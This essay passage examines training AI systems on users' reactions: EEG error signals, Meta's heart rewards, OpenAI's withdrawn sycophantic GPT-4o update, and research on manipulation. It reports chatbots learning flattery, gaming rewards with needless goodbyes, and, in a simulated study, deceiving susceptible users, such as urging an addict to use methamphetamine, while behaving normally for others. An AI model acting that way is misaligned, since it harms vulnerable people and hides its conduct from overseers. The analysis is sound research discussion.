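For most owners, a button is much easier to use than EEG, which requires a headset. The most accurate kind in Vukelić and colleagues' study also needed gel under each electrode. Dry electrodes are quicker to put on but less accurate. Given one correct and one incorrect movement, the best decoder gave the incorrect one the higher error score 91 per cent of the time with gel electrodes and 84 per cent with dry ones. The researchers also asked participants to save blinking, eye movements and teeth grinding for the breaks as far as possible, which would be difficult during everyday tasks such as cooking.

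Unlike a button, a decoder has to be calibrated. Vukelić and colleagues recorded 500 robot movements per person in their first study to train and test their decoders. Owners might have to repeat the calibration for each new kind of task. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against reusing a decoder on another task without recalibrating it. Their decoders detected 66 per cent of the robot's wrong head movements when trained on the robot, but only 35 per cent when trained on the cursor.

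The brain responds to an error within half a second, while changes in the face can begin several seconds before or after an event. But EEG may save little time compared with asking people to press a key. Ehrlich and Cheng's decoders used EEG from up to 0.6 seconds after each movement, and their participants took only about 0.4 seconds to press a key when a square appeared, though deciding whether a robot has made a mistake would probably take longer.

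It is also harder to tell when to look for a brain response if a mistake develops gradually, such as when a robot's elbow drifts towards a glass. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), participants pressed a button when they noticed a wrong movement, and the researchers used those presses to find the matching part of the EEG. Zhang and colleagues also used the button press after each judgement to locate it. If the owner of a kitchen robot pressed a button on noticing a mistake, the robot wouldn't need the EEG to detect that they had noticed it.

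The button is also better for privacy, because the owner decides when to press it and each press reveals one judgement. EEG records continuously, so someone could later search the recordings for things she never meant to share. Zhang and colleagues call for encryption, informed consent and protection against unauthorised decoding of people's private thoughts and feelings.

The strongest reason to use EEG is to help people who can't press a button or speak, such as some people with motor neurone disease. Zhang and colleagues designed their system with such people in mind, but trained it on data from ten healthy people who could press buttons. Someone who can't would need another way to label their recordings, or a decoder that works on a new person without calibration. Zhang and colleagues report that performance without calibration is still limited.

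## Evidence from systems trained on users' reactions

Companies that run chatbots can easily collect reactions from millions of people without cameras or electrodes. Users press a heart or a thumbs-up, copy an answer, complain or swear. Most of these reactions aren't emotions. People press hearts for many reasons, and a cheerful person might complain that a chart has no label on its y-axis. Developers have still used several of these reactions to train language models.

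### Hearts as a reward

People who use Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts as a reward.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of responses on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up clicks, the figure was 5 per cent. Both figures adjust for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but they are still correlations. Someone who likes the chatbot from the start may press more hearts and also come back, so persuading her to press another heart may not make her more likely to return.

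Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to only about one response in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which responses would get one, using a million responses, a tenth of them with hearts. When the model compared a response that had a heart with one that didn't, it scored the one with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

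The reward model therefore predicted hearts very well, but hearts are a narrow measure of what people want. Users gave them mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often to end a chat on a friendly note. The reward model gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages and farewells. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

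Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger language model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three also learned from rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from annotators' judgements. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
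|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline, which is good evidence that training on a reaction can make it more common. The moderate version's gain of 9.7 per cent is less certain. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent when they calculated its significance, but one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and press many hearts.

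Both versions scored lower on helpfulness than the baseline. Han and colleagues report a 16 per cent drop for the aggressive version, but the percentage means little because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. If the scores follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent of the time.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Similarly, Yudkowsky's imagined machine made molecular smiley faces because they resembled the examples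 that had earned a reward.

The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. For every million responses, the aggressive version produced about 21,000 more containing "bye" than the baseline did. If each was twice as likely as an ordinary response to receive a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. The chatbot also became more cheerful, which may explain more of the gain. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

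It is harder to say whether the warmer tone was a failure. A lonely user may really want a kinder chatbot and send a heart for that reason. The live test can't distinguish that user from one who enjoyed a compliment but would have benefited more from a question.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

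The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thinks the clicks probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its account includes no comparison of the model with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

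Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no check before release measured flattery specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but long-term signals are harder to learn from. Han and colleagues caution that whether people keep using a chatbot can be much harder to predict than heart reactions. Whether someone returns next month depends on dozens of conversations and on many things unrelated to the chatbot.

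### Three ways to earn a thumbs-up

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot is still furious with her brother and asks a chatbot to check a message she is about to send him. She might give a thumbs-up to a reply that serves her by pointing out the sentence she will regret. She might also give one to a reply that flatters her by calling the message fair and brave, or to one that makes her angrier by reminding her of the other times he has let her down, so that she is grateful to have an ally.

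If e is what she feels after reading the response, the probability that she clicks is

P(click | response) = Σₑ P(click | response, e) · P(e | response)

Better advice and flattery both raise the first factor, the probability that she clicks given how she feels. Provoking her changes the second factor by making her more likely to be in a state in which she clicks. In the earlier models of choice, the owner's mood affected her request, and the robot had to allow for it. Here the system's response can change her mood, and training on clicks rewards it for doing so.

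For example, suppose that when she is angry, she gives a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of responses that take her side, and when she is calm, to 40 per cent. If she is equally likely to stay angry or calm down, such a response has a 60 per cent chance of getting a thumbs-up. Adding a sentence that keeps her angry raises this to 80 per cent, although the advice is no better. Training makes whatever has earned more thumbs-ups more common, so the system can learn to add such sentences without representing her anger or intending to cause it.

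In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, which were also language models, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The trained models learned to deceive and manipulate these users. In one conversation, one of these models told a recovering addict that he needed a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

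When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behave normally with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would probably see nothing wrong. Adding safety training or using other language models to filter the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore showed that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it did not measure how often this would happen in a product. About five months later, the GPT-4o update showed that a milder version of the problem could reach the public. Neither OpenAI's account of the update nor Meta's account of its live test describes a model that singled out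 susceptible users.

Training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, even if the developer never trains on users' reactions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five language models to write in a warmer style. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. The warm versions were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

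This finding matters for a system that learns from heart reactions, because such training made Meta's chatbot warmer. It also suggests a particular danger for systems that respond to emotion. The warm models in this study were least reliable with people who were both sad and mistaken, who may need accurate information more than anyone.

### What a missing click means

Flattery affects what a click means, but most responses get no click. Suppose half of a chatbot's responses satisfy people, and one in a thousand receives a heart, always from a satisfied user. The absence of a heart lowers the probability that a response satisfied the user only from 50 to 49.95 per cent. A learner that counts every response without a heart as a failure will misjudge about half of them.

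People also react more often to some kinds of response than to others. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example that users might copy a useful factual answer into a document, but few copy a friendly remark, however much they enjoyed it. A learner that counts copies as approval will underrate friendly remarks and overrate factual answers.

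Wang and colleagues propose a method called ImplicitRM that estimates two probabilities for each response: p, that the user likes it, and t, that the user would act on liking it by copying. If nobody copies the response, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose p is 0.6. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer with t at 0.5, the probability falls from 60 to 43 per cent. For a friendly remark with t at 0.05, it falls only to 59 per cent. The method uses these probabilities to decide how much weight to give each uncopied response as a good or a bad example, retrains both estimates, and repeats.

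Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three sets of responses that had already been rated. It explained 31, 52 and 79 per cent of the variation in the ratings, more than any other method they tried. A simple learner that treated every uncopied response as bad explained 12, 15 and 55 per cent. Reward models trained with ImplicitRM also produced safer chatbots than the simple learner did, as judged by another language model.

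However, Wang and colleagues simulated the copying in these tests from the known ratings, assuming that people copy only what they like. Real users may copy a wrong answer to complain about it, or copy code to find out whether it works. Wang and colleagues suggest that later work should allow for accidental clicks, but deliberate copies of bad answers would be harder to correct for because they aren't random.

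The method also has the same problem as the robot that saw its owner only when she was angry. The robot could infer only the sum of her preference and her anger, and a learner that sees only copies can infer only the product of p and t. If people copy 6 per cent of responses of some kind, 60 per cent of users may like them and a tenth of those copy them, or 10 per cent may like them and most of those copy them. Wang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the probabilities it uses are correct. A developer can't check those probabilities from the copies alone, but could check them by asking a small random sample of users whether they liked what they read.

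Even a perfect correction for missing clicks would not solve GPT-4o's problem with flattery. ImplicitRM estimates what every user would approve of, including those who never click. If users approve of flattery, a better estimate of their approval will lead to more of it.

### Complaints in chat logs

A user who types "that's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday" gives a chatbot much more information than a thumbs-down does. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two large collections of real conversations. They classified the messages by what people wrote rather than what they felt, counting praise as positive feedback, and corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing details as negative.

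Feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, and most of it was negative. Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the chatbot for complying with improper requests. Others used praise to encourage it to do something harmful. A system trained to repeat whatever people praised would learn to comply with improper or harmful requests.

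Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger language model write new answers to requests where people had complained about the original answer. It answered each request once after seeing the complaint and once from scratch. They then trained two smaller models on each set of answers. The models trained on the answers that used complaints did better in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worse in all four on a test of longer and harder questions.

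Liu and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the harder questions stated exactly what the user wanted. A model trained on answers to complaints may learn to guess at unspoken wishes when it should follow the instructions. Finding complaints automatically was also unreliable. A language model sorting messages into praise, complaints and neither was right about 55 per cent of the time in fully labelled conversations.

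Other methods have given better results. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a method that treats answers followed by signs of dissatisfaction as bad examples and takes its good examples from the model's own new answers, because satisfied users rarely say so. It reports gains of up to 7.6 per cent over the original models on the same harder test. A learner can therefore benefit from complaints, though these results don't show how much of the gain came from the complaints and how much from the rest of the training method.

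Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that earlier studies underestimated how useful complaints are because of how those studies scored answers. They introduced errors into good answers, for example by swapping a cause and its effect, and asked language models to improve the answers with or without a simulated user's explanation of the error. The larger of two models fixed 96 per cent of the errors with the explanation and 86 per cent without it. In tests using real chat logs, the same model resolved 89 per cent of the problems users had complained about when it was given the complaint and 70 per cent when it wasn't.

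They then took the real cases in which only the answer that used the complaint had resolved the problem, and asked another language model which answer was better. It chose the right one 34 per cent of the time for the larger model's answers and 54 per cent for the smaller model's. It seems to have missed errors that the model writing the answers had also missed, and to have been swayed by improvements in style. Liu and colleagues scored their results with a reward model and a language model, so they may also have missed real improvements.

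The evidence from real complaints is weaker than these figures suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an automatic check to judge whether each answer had resolved the complaint. Its results matched human judgments of a sample only slightly better than chance (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the deliberately introduced errors. The researchers also didn't train a model. They expect complaints to improve training, but they tested only whether a complaint helps repair the answer it refers to.

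Many complaints reflect one person's preferences more than those of people in general. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to exclude feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This removed about half of the complaints. These complaints are noise for a company training one chatbot for everybody, but they may be the most useful ones for a robot with one owner.

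### Voices and simulated feelings

Tech Brew (2025) reports that Alan Cowen, the psychologist who led the study of reactions to 2,185 videos described earlier, founded Hume AI in 2021 to train models on people's emotional feedback. The company has since shifted to voice software that combines language with tone.

One of Hume AI's stated principles is that algorithms should be guided by our emotions so that they serve our preferences. In a later article, the company claims that models learn to respond with the right warmth or steadiness only from detailed signals during training, not from instructions such as "sound empathetic". Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, calls Hume AI's method "reinforcement learning from human expression".

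These claims come from a company that sells the technology, and they don't establish that it learns what people want. A user may sound pleased because the advice was good or because it flattered her, and she may give a thumbs-up for either reason. The claims also cover two different aims, speaking in a suitable tone and learning users' preferences. Training on vocal expression could plausibly achieve the first, and listeners could judge whether it had. Testing whether a user's tone reveals her preferences would require comparing a learner that hears people's voices with one that has only their words and choices.

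Developers can simulate users' emotions instead of recording real people. *RLVER* (2025) trained a language model in conversations with simulated users, which were also run by a language model and each had a personality, a background and goals. The simulated user updated an emotion score after each reply, and the final score served as the reward. A model with seven billion parameters improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support while largely keeping its ability in maths and coding.

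This shows that a language model can learn to improve the score. But the test also used simulated users built the same way, so the gain may partly reflect what this kind of simulator rewards. If the score rises whenever the model validates a simulated user's feelings, the model will learn to validate everything. Real people sometimes find this irritating, and some need to hear that they are wrong.

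Simulated users could be more useful for testing whether a learner can infer wants from feelings. The designer writes the user's goals and can hide them from the learner, then check the learner's guesses against them. For example, a designer could give one simulated owner a strong wish to protect her glasses and another a strong wish to save time, and have both react to the robot's work. The designer could then measure whether seeing these reactions improves the learner's estimate of each owner's wishes. Like the experiments with Grace, whose face always matched what she wanted, this would test the learner's reasoning but not whether real people react the same way.

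### Putting emotion in the state

A designer can make a system respond to feelings without rewarding it for producing them. In reinforcement learning, the state is the information a system uses to choose an action, and the reward is what it tries to increase. If a robot's state includes its owner's anger, the robot can work more quietly when she is angry without being rewarded for calming her down.

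Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a system of this kind for mental health care and similar uses. Its state combines facts about the user, a history of the user's behaviour and an estimate of their current emotion. However, emotion also enters the reward:

R = w₁ · engagement + w₂ · emotional alignment − w₃ · safety violation

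Here emotional alignment measures how well an action suits the user's emotional state, and the weights w set how much each part matters. The last part applies only if the action breaks a safety rule. The system must also keep the expected total emotional and ethical harm below a fixed limit. Keerthana and Gupta leave tests of the proposal to future work.

Rewarding a system for actions that suit someone's mood is different from rewarding it for improving their mood, but it could still encourage the system to produce moods that are easy to suit. The engagement term may be a bigger problem, because putting emotion in the state is safe only if feelings can't raise the reward in some other way, and feelings can easily raise engagement.

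Detecting emotion could even make matters worse. Suppose sound advice earns approval from 60 per cent of users, while flattery earns it from 50 per cent of calm users and 80 per cent of sad ones, and one user in ten is sad. A system that can't detect sadness does better by giving everyone sound advice, which earns 60 per cent approval, than by flattering everyone, which earns 53 per cent. A system that can detect sadness will flatter the sad users and advise the rest, because that earns 62 per cent. The models that Williams and colleagues trained similarly singled out the susceptible users.

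A limit on total harm might not prevent this, because the system could still concentrate the harm on a few people. If the limit allows harm in 2 per cent of conversations, the system could stay within it while harming the same vulnerable 2 per cent of users every time. A designer would need a separate limit for each person, or at least for each vulnerable group.

Han and colleagues suggest another kind of limit for Meta's chatbot. The reward could count hearts only for responses that are already very helpful, instead of adding hearts to helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. This would probably prevent the crudest exploitation, but it would still depend on the helpfulness score, which comes from annotators who may also like flattery.

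### Using reactions to find failures

A safer approach is to keep reactions out of the reward and use them to find problems. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contains a possible example. Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* quotes a report that the program searches users' messages for curses and other phrases that suggest frustration. Kim, who had written about the code, told Scientific American that the detector is a simple text search that only tracks how often users get frustrated and doesn't change how the model responds.

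The detector measures users' words, which don't always reflect how they feel about the assistant. A programmer who is delighted with the assistant may swear at her own bug, while another may despair and give up but stay polite. This matters less when a company compares two versions of a product, as long as users of both versions swear about their own bugs equally often. If swearing doubles after an update, the company should investigate.

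But a measure can shape a system even if it is never part of the reward. A company that tests ten versions and always releases the one with the least swearing is selecting for whatever reduces swearing, which might be better answers or more soothing ones. OpenAI's favourable test of the GPT-4o update influenced a single release decision in this way. This selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning, which compares very large numbers of responses, and people can overrule the test result. They are more likely to do so if the company also tests directly for flattery and errors.

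Reactions could also help developers choose what to train on. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues used complaints only to select conversations. They had a stronger model answer the selected requests from scratch, without seeing the complaints, and trained two smaller models on its answers. Compared with choosing conversations at random, this helped one smaller model on short questions and hurt the other. It helped neither on harder questions. Complaints may show where a chatbot fails but not which training examples would best improve it.

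### Asking instead of guessing

A robot can also respond to a reaction by asking its owner a question, as Candon proposed. A frown or a curse shows at most that something is wrong, but the owner can say what it is.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much this could help, though it involved no emotions. They varied how much the simulated user told the model about an error and measured how often the model fixed it.

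| What the simulated user said | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

A correctly interpreted frown is like the second row, and an answer to a well-chosen question is like the third or fourth. For the smaller model, learning only that something was wrong provided about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. The simulated user was always right that there was an error, but a real frown may be about something else. If the robot misinterprets the frown, a question does less damage than a penalty would, because the owner can correct the mistake.

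Questions take people's time and attention, which is why Liu and colleagues wanted to learn from existing messages. In the earlier example, about 15 per cent of the frustration detector's alarms reflected a reaction to the robot. Suppose an interruption lowers the owner's reward by 1 unit. If the robot is about to do something that would lower her reward by 10 units if the alarm is right, asking prevents an average loss of 1.5 units, which justifies the interruption. If the mistake would lower her reward by only 5 units, asking prevents an average loss of about 0.8, and the robot should carry on. The robot should therefore ask about the glasses more readily than about which shelf the bowls belong on.

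She also has to be able to answer the question honestly. "Are you happy with how I'm doing this?" may get a polite yes, and a furious owner might say no to anything. "Should I wash the glasses by hand?" gives the robot an answer it can use, though it should still allow for her anger. If the answer matters a lot, the robot could put the glasses aside and ask her in the morning.

This design could still fail if the developer rewarded the robot whenever she said everything was fine. The robot could then learn to ask when she was in a good mood, or before she had found the broken glass in the cupboard. Her answers should change the robot's estimate of what she wants, but the robot should not be rewarded for getting one answer rather than another.
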